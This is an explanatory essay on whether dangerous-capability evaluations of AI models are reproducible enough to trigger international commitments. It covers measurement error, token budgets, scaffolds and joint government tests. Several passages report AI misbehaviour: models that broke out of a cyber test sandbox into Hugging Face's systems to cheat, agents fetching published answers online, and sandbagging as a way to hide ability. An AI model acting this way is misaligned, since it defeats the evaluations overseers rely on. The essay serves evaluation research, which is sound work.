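# Can dangerous-capability evaluations be reproducible enough to trigger international commitments?

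## What a dangerous-capability evaluation is, and how one could trigger a commitment

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause large-scale harm. Testers have concentrated on cyberattacks, biological weapons, and AI systems that copy themselves and keep themselves running. AI companies began writing such tests into their safety policies in 2023, and several governments now run their own. The tests are meant to give warning, so states could agree in advance that a certain result obliges them to act, for instance by holding back a model's release or guarding the model against theft. Such an agreement would depend on the quality of the measurement. A government that distrusts its rival will want to know whether a second laboratory would have got the same result, and whether that result reflects the real danger.

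### Models, agents and scaffolds

A model is a very large mathematical function. A developer sets its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, by training it on text, code and other data. A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. To make it act, someone wraps it in ordinary software, called a scaffold, that passes its output to tools such as a command line or a web browser, feeds the results back, keeps notes and repeats the cycle. A model working through a scaffold towards a goal over many steps is called an agent.

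What a model can do in a test depends on the scaffold, the instructions and the token budget, which is the amount of text the model may read and write in one attempt and a rough measure of the computing spent on it. Elicitation is the evaluator's work of bringing out the model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget and further training. The protocol is the full written set of choices for running and scoring the test. Karnofsky (2024) warns in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* that a model that seems to lack an ability may show it under different prompts or with more tools, and that a model that seems to have an ability may only have memorised similar tasks. Sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by the model or by whoever trained or submitted it, is another reason a model may seem to lack an ability it has.

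Reproducibility also depends on access to the model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so two laboratories can be sure they are testing the same model. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and outsiders test whatever the developer connects them to.

### Three examples

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a skill as dangerous only if it substantially lowers some obstacle on a realistic route to harm, so an impressive skill can still be harmless. Dangerous-capability evaluations try to detect skills that are dangerous in this sense.

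In a cyberattack evaluation, testers might put an agent into an isolated computer network and tell it to obtain a file that only an administrator can open. They run the task many times and record how often the agent succeeds, or how far it gets. The isolation can fail. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in one of its internal cyber evaluations had found a way onto the internet, broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and taken information that helped them cheat on the test. A score obtained that way doesn't measure how well the models perform the tasks the testers set, although the break-in was itself strong evidence that they can carry out cyberattacks.

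Biological tests usually measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than with other resources, such as an internet search. In the most direct design in Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, novices carry out a simulation of the core steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without. The difference in their success rates is the uplift. Cheaper designs test a single skill that experts regard as the bottleneck, such as laboratory technique, or check whether a new model scores below an older one that its developer has already judged safe.

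To test for self-replication, an evaluator might give an agent a small budget and a cloud-computing account, then instruct it to copy its own weights to a new server, start the copy and keep it running. The role of these tests in company policy is less settled. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists autonomous replication among the areas where the company was still working out how the harm would happen and how to test for it.

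### Repeatability, reproducibility and validity

The international standard ISO 5725 sets out the terms measurement scientists use to assess whether a result can be trusted. Its first part, ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), defines repeatability as how closely results agree when the same operator applies the same method to identical items, using the same equipment in the same place within a short time. Reproducibility is how closely results agree when different laboratories, with different operators and equipment, apply the same method to identical items.

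Bathroom scales illustrate the difference between repeatability, reproducibility and accuracy. A person who weighs exactly 70 kilograms steps on a scale at home three times, and it reads 72.1, 72.0 and 72.1, so it is highly repeatable. The scale at the gym consistently reads 69.0 and the one at the clinic 70.4, so the measurement is not reproducible across the three places. If all three places bought the same make of scale, made to read two kilograms too high, every reading would be 72. The measurement would then be reproducible but still wrong because of what ISO calls bias of the measurement method.

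Suppose the factory corrects its mistake, and an insurer then uses the readings to decide who is at risk of heart disease. Every scale is now repeatable, reproducible and correct, but the insurer may still misjudge a muscular athlete because weight is a poor proxy for heart health. The test lacks validity, meaning that it does not measure the danger it is taken to measure. Tests that are valid but not reproducible are also common. For example, a doctor's examination bears directly on heart disease, but two doctors may disagree about the same patient.

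The Frontier Model Forum counts findings from AI evaluations as valid when the evaluations accurately measure the capabilities they claim to assess and give reliable evidence about risk. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND by Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), distinguishes internal from external validity. A result is internally valid if it is true of the model in the test setting, rather than an accident of question wording or small samples. It is externally valid if it is a fair guide to what happens outside the test. The paper uses "reproducibility" more narrowly than ISO does, to mean getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. Rerunning someone's code is a useful check, but it would not settle a dispute between two governments. That would require agreement between separate laboratories, which is reproducibility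 in ISO's sense.

ISO's basic statistical model shows why repetition alone cannot supply that agreement. It writes any single result y as

y = m + B + e

where m is the average over all laboratories, B is the persistent deviation of one laboratory from that average, and e is the random error of one run. If B and e are independent, their variances add: the variance between results from different laboratories is the variance of B plus the variance of e. Suppose, with invented figures, that repeated runs in one laboratory scatter with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and that the laboratories' own habits differ with a standard deviation of 4. Single results from different laboratories then scatter with a standard deviation of 5, the square root of 9 plus 16. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, two honest laboratories testing the same model will differ by more than about 14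 points one time in twenty. More runs in each laboratory shrink the 3 and leave the 4 where it was.

The standard applies imperfectly to AI. It covers methods that yield a single value on a continuous scale, so a success rate over many attempts roughly fits, but a verdict such as "this model has reached the critical level" does not. The standard also depends on every laboratory testing an identical item. Chemists can meet this condition by dividing a sample into portions, but AI testers have to establish that they were all given the same version of a model, with the same safeguards switched on or off.

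### The form of a trigger

A trigger is a rule that ties a test result to an obligation agreed in advance: if a model scores above X on test T under protocol P, the parties must do Y. Under a hypothetical agreement, if a model completes more than half of an agreed set of simulated network attacks, with an agreed scaffold and token budget, no party may deploy it until its weights are protected at a stated level of security. X is a capability threshold, meaning a stated level of ability at which some action is required. The term is used more loosely elsewhere. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines a capability threshold by a capability together with the safeguards adequate to it, and reserves "red line" for a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

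The idea comes from the "if-then commitments" that Karnofsky helped to develop in 2023: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place. His example is a model whose advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. A developer could deploy such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and could store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that couldn't meet those conditions should neither deploy nor store the model. Much of the appeal is political, because people who think the danger is close and people who think it may never come can sign the same text. The doubters expect to have to do little beyond the testing. Rival governments that disagree about AI could find it acceptable for the same reason.

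Karnofsky's rule, however, is defined by a capability, while a trigger is set at a score. Nobody can run the experiment that would link the two, which is to give novices a model and some equipment and see whether they release a weapon. Testers can only run approximations, from laboratory work with a harmless substitute organism down to sets of biology questions. Most of these are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably far from the danger, but passing them doesn't show whether a model is close. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, so that the obligation starts when tests suggest that the capability is near. A guard band moves the trigger point the other way, by adding a margin to the threshold so that measurement error alone rarely sets off the obligation. Negotiators would have to choose the size of each.

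### Who runs the tests, and the rules they already follow

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their own models. The best-known government testers are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), a group of ten government testing bodies that has run joint tests. Private evaluators include METR and Apollo Research. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would work inside the company. Their work would cover its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, but not dangerous capabilities.

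Trigger-like rules are already common in AI companies' safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have followed. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires such safeguards during development.

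The Critical rule was first used in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, based on tests and expert assessments of an upcoming model, Astra, the company "cannot rule out" that it had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the threshold, the first to do so. The company also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. These last two steps are weaker evidence that test results triggered the commitment, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the Hugging Face break-in as a reason alongside the Astra results.

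So a rule tied to capability can stop work at a leading company, even when stopping sets the company back. But this rule differs greatly from the formula above. The Critical threshold describes a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. It includes no test or score, and OpenAI itself decides what counts as "many" or "hardened". OpenAI could also change the rule, and within two weeks it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

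Anthropic's experience is less encouraging. When it announced the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) said that capability levels set in advance had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the results came in. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for asking others to act. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still pairs thresholds with safeguards, but it presents the most demanding safeguards as industry-wide recommendations that the company cannot promise to follow alone. It also says that Anthropic cannot yet specify which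 evaluations will determine whether a threshold has been passed.

A company can settle such doubts by being cautious at its own expense. A state has no reason to expect that of a rival.

### Four conditions for a trigger between states

In late 2024 Schuett and colleagues surveyed 166 experts on AI thresholds. Most wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify, that governments could enforce and that allowed for uncertainty. They agreed that a company should report crossing a threshold, but not on what else it should do, and some doubted that thresholds were the right tool. For states that distrust each other, preferences like these become four strict conditions.

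1. Other laboratories get the same result under an agreed protocol. Differences between laboratories need to be small beside the gap between a model's score and the threshold, or the choice of laboratory will decide the outcome.

2. The result means the danger it names. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a model were much better at writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus than non-experts with only the internet, and a separate laboratory trial in which access to models made no significant difference to completing the work. A trigger tied to the writing test and a trigger tied to the laboratory test could give opposite answers.

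3. A distrustful party can confirm it. Agreement among friendly laboratories does not help a government that suspects its rival of submitting a weakened model, or of training one to sandbag. Confirmation has to work even though developers guard their weights and governments guard their most sensitive test questions.

4. The error rate suits the cost of the obligation. If Y is a duty to notify the other parties, they can put up with many false alarms. If Y is a halt to training, one false alarm may be enough to break the agreement, and one missed danger may be worse. A reporting duty under EU law therefore asks much less of the measurement than a pledge between the United States and China to stop work on a model.

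## Why the same model gets different scores: computing budget, scaffold and prompts

Two laboratories that agree on a set of tasks can still run different tests, because each has to decide how many tokens the model may use, how many answers it may submit, which scaffold it uses, how to word the questions and how to mark the answers. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) defines a score as the expected success rate of a model given certain tasks, information, environment, scaffold and budget, so a score describes the whole configuration and not the model alone. These choices feed into ISO's B, which repeated runs do not shrink. Their effects on scores range from a fraction of a point to tens of points.

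### Computing budget

An agent attacking a network uses tokens at every step as it reads files, tries something, sees it fail and tries something else. If the token budget runs out, the attempt usually counts as a failure, even if the model was one step from finishing. Budgets used to matter less because, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, earlier models tended to lose track of what they had done, so extra tokens mostly added cost. Since November 2025, leading models have been able to make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow.

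The broadest measurement of the effect also comes from AISI. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring rule. Adding AISI's existing results on two hacking benchmarks brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks. Each model made five attempts at each task in each condition. Token caps ranged from 5 million to 100 million per attempt, far above the published defaults on most benchmarks. When an attempt grew too long for the model to take in at once, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary.

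The study reports a curve for each model where other studies often report one number. For attempt i, let sᵢ be its final score, which on most of the benchmarks is 1 if the model ever solved the task and 0 if it never did. Let κᵢ be the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score. Then

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

S(t) = (S₁(t) + S₂(t) + … + Sₙ(t)) / n

S(t) is the share of attempts that succeed within t tokens. Suppose that three of five attempts succeed, after 400,000, 3 million and 20 million tokens. A laboratory that caps attempts at 1 million tokens would be correct to report a success rate of 20%, and one that caps them at 50 million would be correct to report 60%.

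To check whether a curve is still rising when the test stops, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

g = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Dividing the gain from the last doubling by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.3) converts it into percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. A curve that climbs from 57% to 60% over the last doubling has a g of about 10. The study treats a g below 1 as weak growth.

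The table gives the average gain on the five main benchmarks when the budget rose from the usual published level to the study's cap. Where published budgets vary, the table uses the highest. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's cap (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
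|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores rose only slightly with extra tokens, but the token budget also grew by only about a third. Relative to the size of the increase, the gain was nearly as large as on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at the cap. SWE-Bench Pro scores were nearly flat, and HealthBench scores stayed flat through a 600-fold increase in budget. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because it is based on 12 tasks. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the gain also varied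 between models by almost as much as the average gain.

The hacking results matter most for dangerous-capability evaluations. One of the two benchmarks consists of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent proves it has broken into a system by retrieving hidden text. All ten models AISI tested on it were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. In the March results, about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes the same pattern on longer simulated attacks.

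McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help most where a model can use them to search, check its work and revise. A model can test whether an exploit works and try again if it fails, but it has no comparable test for medical advice. Longer tasks also need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the tokens that agents needed for cyber and software tasks with the time a skilled person would take. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. A cap on tokens therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these include serious cyberattacks.

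Headline figures depend heavily on the token budget. AISI often summarises a model's cyber ability as a time horizon, which is how long a human would need for the tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, the estimate rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI notes elsewhere that the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate is partly an extrapolation.

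### Attempts, feedback and marking

Scores also depend on the rules for submitting answers. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeatedly within one attempt and counted the best result. This raised scores by 6 points on FrontierMath, 14 on SWE-Bench Pro and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with counting only the first submission. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the software reported whether each answer was correct and 9 when it returned a neutral acknowledgement.

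The fair rule depends on the danger the test represents. An attacker who tries a stolen password learns at once whether it works, so a hacking test can reasonably give the model the same feedback. A novice who follows a laboratory procedure may learn only much later that a step failed, if at all, so a biology test that corrects the model after every answer would make the model look more useful than it is.

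Evaluators can also split the same token budget differently. Giving a model ten short attempts instead of one long one, and counting a success if any of the ten works, raised the average score on HealthBench from 50% to 78%. The gain was about 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with short attempts, because their best work came late in long ones.

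Marking also adds errors. The study used a small, older model to mark Humanity's Last Exam. When McFadyen and colleagues checked a sample of its marks against those of two stronger models, it had passed 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers but failed 22 of 184 correct ones.

### Scaffolds

Published comparisons suggest that scaffolds greatly affect a model's score, but few measure how much the score would change if evaluators ran the same test again. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro with one scaffold (also called a harness) and 55.4% with another. It also cites gaps of up to 48 points for a single model on a different benchmark.

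Liu and Han (2026) did that missing check in *What Does a Harness Buy?*. They ran seven models through three widely used coding scaffolds on a set of software-repair tasks, then repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating a run typically changed the result from pass to fail, or the reverse, on 13% of tasks. Swapping the scaffold also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%. No scaffold was best for every model. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) likewise found differences of 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, and only the largest was distinguishable from chance. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested agents on AI research tasks. Three models kept the same ranking under three scaffold settings, and the settings differed mainly in how consistent the results were from run to run.

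Still, some pairings of model and scaffold can produce much lower scores. In Liu and Han's larger set of 445 tasks, one Chinese model scored 8 to 9 points lower with a scaffold called OpenCode than with the other two scaffolds, probably because OpenCode did not ask the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. On the hardest tasks, a different model scored 14 points higher with OpenCode than with one of the other scaffolds. A laboratory that validated its scaffold on one country's models could therefore mismeasure another country's models without knowing it.

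Scaffolds that organise the work differently can produce larger gaps than the competent, similar coding tools discussed so far. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on general-assistant tasks, such as finding facts on the web and combining them with the contents of a file. One scaffold was a simple loop of thinking and acting, one divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and one wrote a full plan before acting. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder questions varied by 28 points depending on the scaffold, or by 14 if attempts spoiled by a software fault are counted as failures rather than left out. The simple loop also had a different set of tools, so the design of the scaffold may not explain the whole difference. Before collecting data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results did not support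 this.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), the largest of these controlled comparisons, scored 60,112 responses from six models, which answered questions either directly or through one of three scaffolds. The type of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Two of the scaffolds changed the average score by less than 2 points. These results offer limited reassurance about dangerous-capability evaluations, because the benchmarks measured safety behaviour (social bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user and needless refusals) and did not test whether a model could do anything dangerous. The tasks also did not require long sequences of action, where scaffolds matter most.

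The average also hides large effects that cancel out. Gringras's third scaffold splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the replies. It lowered measured safety by 7.3 points overall. On the flattery benchmark, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A trigger applies to one model at a time, so a small average effect across models does little to rule out a wrong verdict on any one of them.

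A scaffold can also account for much of a model's score. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, had strong models write scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, on four tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. The best scaffold raised its average accuracy from 49% to 91% without any training. Much of the gain came from moving the reasoning into ordinary computer code, and on one of the four tests, the model that wrote the scaffold had found rules that were enough to produce the answers. The 91% therefore measures the model and the code together. An attacker could also combine a model with code, but code that exploits the regularities of one test may be useless for anything else.

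The studies suggest that swapping one good general-purpose scaffold for another usually has little effect on scores in coding tasks. A scaffold matters when it lacks something the model needs, such as room to finish a response, or when it supplies part of the solution. Laboratories can check for both problems in advance if they share the scaffold code.

They would also have to fix the scaffold and the budget together. Vats and Golev found that the tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times between scaffolds. One reason is the fixed block of instructions that a scaffold sends with every step, which ranged from 800 to 16,600 tokens in Liu and Han's tests. The same token cap will therefore stop an agent much earlier under one scaffold than under another. "Budget" also needs a definition, because McFadyen and colleagues count everything the model reads and writes, while *How Much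 Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* counts only what it writes.

### Question format and prompts

Gringras attributed the trouble with the third scaffold largely to question format. When the scaffold split up the questions, it usually dropped the multiple-choice options, so the copies of the model answered as if the questions were open-ended. In a separate experiment, scores on the same questions differed by about 5 to 20 points between the two formats. Without the options, models appeared less biased and much less prone to flattery.

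The result closest to a capability evaluation came from MMLU, a general-knowledge test that Gringras included as a control. Removing the multiple-choice options lowered scores by 9 points. Part of the drop may come from the marking, because software read the multiple-choice answers while another model judged the open-ended ones. Two laboratories that put the same biology questions in different formats could expect a discrepancy of similar size. Gringras also cites work in which merely reordering the options moved accuracy by 13% to 75%, depending on the benchmark.

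A model's answers also depend on who seems to be asking. In another study that Gringras cites, five models gave less information about a medical case when the question seemed to come from a patient than when it seemed to come from a doctor. A tester of biological uplift who writes as a curious amateur may get less information from a model than one who writes as a working virologist.

Even a setting that sounds like a technical detail can change a score, and its effect can depend on the scaffold. Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can switch this on or off. When Liu and Han switched it off for one model, its score fell by 11 points with one scaffold and rose by 2 to 3 points with the other two. Yet *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate language models, found that only 21% of the full-text papers on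 reasoning models reported their reasoning setting.

### Errors that run mostly one way

Most of these problems lower scores. A model can fail because it ran out of tokens, the scaffold cut off its response, the prompt discouraged it from trying or the marker missed a correct answer. It is much harder to succeed by accident at a task with dozens of steps. A success therefore shows that the model can do the task under those conditions, whereas a failure shows only that it did not do so with this set-up. AISI likewise treats a score as a lower bound if the curve is still rising when the test stops. McFadyen and colleagues describe even their high-budget results as conservative, because they used one simple scaffold and did not tune it to each benchmark.

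The bound can also go out of date after the test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a review of 12 companies' safety policies, points out that better scaffolds may require new safeguards even if the model stays the same. A government that tested a model in January might have to test it again in June with the same weights.

Some errors make scores too high instead. Liu and Han threw out their early runs because the agent had fetched the published solution online in 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models. Models may also have memorised test questions, evaluators may give feedback that no real attacker would have, and a scaffold may contain part of the answer. These errors are serious, but they tend to leave evidence in the records of a run or in the scaffold's code. Poor elicitation is harder to detect, because the records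 cannot show whether a better set-up would have succeeded.

This asymmetry is a reason not to settle disagreements between laboratories by averaging their scores. If one laboratory reports 10% and another 40%, and the records show no cheating or leaked answers, the second laboratory most likely elicited the model's capabilities better. The higher score is then the better guide to what the model can do, allowing for chance.

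Because scores depend on the test setup, a state that wants its model to stay below a threshold also has an incentive to test it weakly. It can choose a modest computing budget and a plain scaffold, then truthfully report a low score without weakening the model.

### Naming a budget, and revising it

An agreed protocol therefore has to specify a token budget. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the success rate kept rising at that pace, about 5 percentage points per doubling of the budget, it would pass 50% at roughly 650 million tokens. If the trigger were set at half of the tasks, the same model would be below the trigger at the first two budgets and above it at the third.

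In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) draft a rule that addresses this problem by fixing the test conditions. A model would get a preset number of attempts at a simulated attack on a company network, with a set scaffold and 100 million tokens per attempt. Stricter safeguards would apply once its completion rate is distinguishable from zero. The paper warns that a threshold without a stated budget is "implicitly permissive", since a model that stays below the threshold at one budget may cross it at a higher one.

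The computing budget set for an evaluation would need to be updated over time, because newer models make better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in the AISI study levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving as the budget grew. In AISI's cyber tests, one recent model's time horizon was about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours at 50 million, and the gap between newer and older models widened with the budget. For models released over the past year, the trend in the leading time horizon was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A treaty that froze the smaller budget would understate the capabilities of each new generation by more than the last, making progress look slower than it was.

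McFadyen and colleagues propose reporting the whole curve and comparing models at matched budgets over a wide shared range. For a trigger, the parties could use the score at a fixed budget to track change over time, and the score at a much larger budget to decide whether the obligation applies. They could raise the larger budget until the curve levels off. AISI is working on a similar idea, "minimum informative budgets", by checking whether extra tokens still let a model complete new tasks.

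A rule of that kind can fail on the longest tasks, because the curve stays at zero until the first success, just as it would for a model with no ability. No model that AISI tested could finish one simulated attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. A laboratory that counted only completed attacks and stopped at 20 million would have wrongly concluded that more tokens were pointless. Counting completed steps would help, as would a minimum budget based on how long the task takes a person.

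The parties would also need much fuller records than evaluators usually publish. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources on seven benchmarks and found that 42 gave no token budget and 47 gave no time limit. Gringras and Salahshoor offer a 13-item checklist for such details.

The financial cost is modest so far. In March 2026, an attempt capped at 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost roughly $3,600 per model. They would also provide the results for every smaller budget at no extra cost, because a single long attempt covers all the budgets below its cap. Where each doubling of the budget adds the same few points, each further gain costs twice as much as the last. AISI mentions a software test on which a recent model used up to a billion tokens. At the March prices, a billion-token attempt would cost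 at least $200, and the same 355 attempts at least $70,000, which a government can afford more easily than a university can. AISI is trying to find ways to predict high-budget results from cheaper runs, but it still lists the feasibility of this as an open question.

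## What happened when several governments tested the same model

A single team can learn which settings affect a score by varying them, but measuring how much results differ between laboratories requires several laboratories to test the same model. The Network has tried this in three joint exercises since November 2024. Its members mainly wanted to improve their methods, so in none of the exercises did each laboratory work alone from the same written protocol, as a measurement scientist would prefer. The exercises are still the most direct evidence of how far government testers agree.

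### The November 2024 pilot

In October and November 2024, testers from the US, the UK and Singapore ran Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on a few public tests. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the Network was then called, published all three countries' scores on two of them, GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension, and a model loses marks if it invents an answer that isn't in the passage. Neither test measures a dangerous capability, and the Network knew that both were probably too easy to separate leading models.

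| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first results (% correct) | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| GSM8K, after joint debugging (% correct) | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1 score, out of 100) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On GSM8K, all three laboratories showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason before answering. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples, but Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one, with nearly three times as many wrong answers. The UK reported a margin of error of ±0.6 points and the US ±0.5. These margins did not account for the gap because repeated runs in one laboratory measure only the random error within that laboratory (e in ISO's formula), and the gap came from differences between laboratories (B).

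The three teams then shared their code and output logs and read transcripts together. They traced the differences to how many tokens the model could spend on reasoning and how the software extracted the final answer from the response. After the debugging, Singapore's score rose to 96.2, within 0.2 points of the American result. The British score stayed 1.6 points below the American one, which is more than the two margins added together. The UK seems to have used different worked examples, which may explain the gap.

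If a trigger had been set at 93%, Singapore's first result would have put the model below it, while the other two would have put it above. The institutes resolved the conflict within weeks, but their experts were meeting every week and had no reason to hide anything. A government that received only its rival's score could not have told whether 89.9% or 96.4% was wrong. The first results are therefore a better guide to what distrustful laboratories would get, although the corrected results show what they could reach if they shared their code and logs.

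The repair also began only because the scores disagreed. If all three laboratories had made the same mistake, their scores would have matched and they would have looked no further. Members discussed pre-registration, in which testers commit to a method before collecting data, as a way to settle differences in advance.

The laboratories deliberately wrote different prompts for SQuAD 2.0. The UK gave basic instructions without examples, and Singapore gave basic instructions with four examples. The US asked the model to reason first and spent extra time tuning detailed instructions for the test. The US result was 9.4 points above the UK's and 5.2 above Singapore's on F1, a score that combines the share of the model's answer that is correct with the share of the correct answer that it includes.

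Nobody had made a mistake, so debugging could not have closed that gap. An agreement that named only SQuAD 2.0 as its test would have permitted all three scores. The parties would have to fix the prompts beforehand, or let each laboratory try for the best score it could get and use the highest. The Network suggested reporting the spread of scores across prompting strategies, which describes the model better but doesn't provide a single number that could trigger a commitment.

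### The second exercise

*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes the Network's next exercise, which tested whether results depend on the language of the test. Members produced 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. They also agreed on the prompts for the hacking tests before starting, which spared them the reconciliation work the pilot had required. But the UK ran all the hacking tests itself, so they could not show whether different laboratories would get the same results.

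Australia and Japan came closer to a reproducibility experiment by rerunning the Mandarin and Japanese questions themselves to see whether the computing environment affected the results. The Network's summary does not include the outcome. Marking was also a problem, as human reviewers disagreed with the automated marks in several languages, especially Telugu and Farsi. Even within one language, and with detailed marking guides, the reviewers found that the same response could be interpreted in different ways.

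### The third exercise's hacking tests

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest exercise so far, and the only one to test agents on a dangerous capability in depth. Nine of the Network's members took part. The US did not, although the testers used CAISI's version of one benchmark. For the cyber part, AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, and on 79 easier tasks from the InterCode benchmark. The Network identifies the models only as E and F, so outsiders cannot repeat the exercise.

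The three laboratories began from a common baseline of ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then each varied different settings. This was an efficient way to learn which settings matter, but it made it hard to tell whether the laboratories agree. The testers' statistical model of the results has terms for the benchmark, the task, the AI model, tokens, tools, prompts and temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's choices are). It has no term for the laboratory, so it gives no estimate of B. The testers used the baseline runs to check that their set-ups matched, but those runs might also have provided an estimate.

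The exercise was more informative about repeatability. In ten attempts at each of the 79 InterCode tasks, Model E solved 39 tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model F did the same on 45. Using the same records, a laboratory that counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded would therefore have scored Model F 57 percentage points higher than one that required all ten to succeed. For Model E the difference would have been 49 points.

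Average success rates were steadier. When the testers compared prompts, the standard deviation between passes through the tasks was about 2 to 3 percentage points on Cybench and as much as 5.5 on InterCode. Additional attempts reduced the uncertainty until about the fifth attempt and did little after that. Two or three points is still a lot on Cybench, where both models solved only about a tenth of the tasks.

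Changing the prompt had no statistically significant effect. But on InterCode, two prompts that were more elaborate lowered Model E's score from 67.5% to about 62%, and one of them lowered Model F's from 56.5% to 50.8%. Those drops are nearly as large as the discrepancy that the pilot's testers spent weeks tracking down. Seah and colleagues list limited statistical power as a weakness of the exercise, so the finding is best read as showing only that any effect was too small for this exercise to detect.

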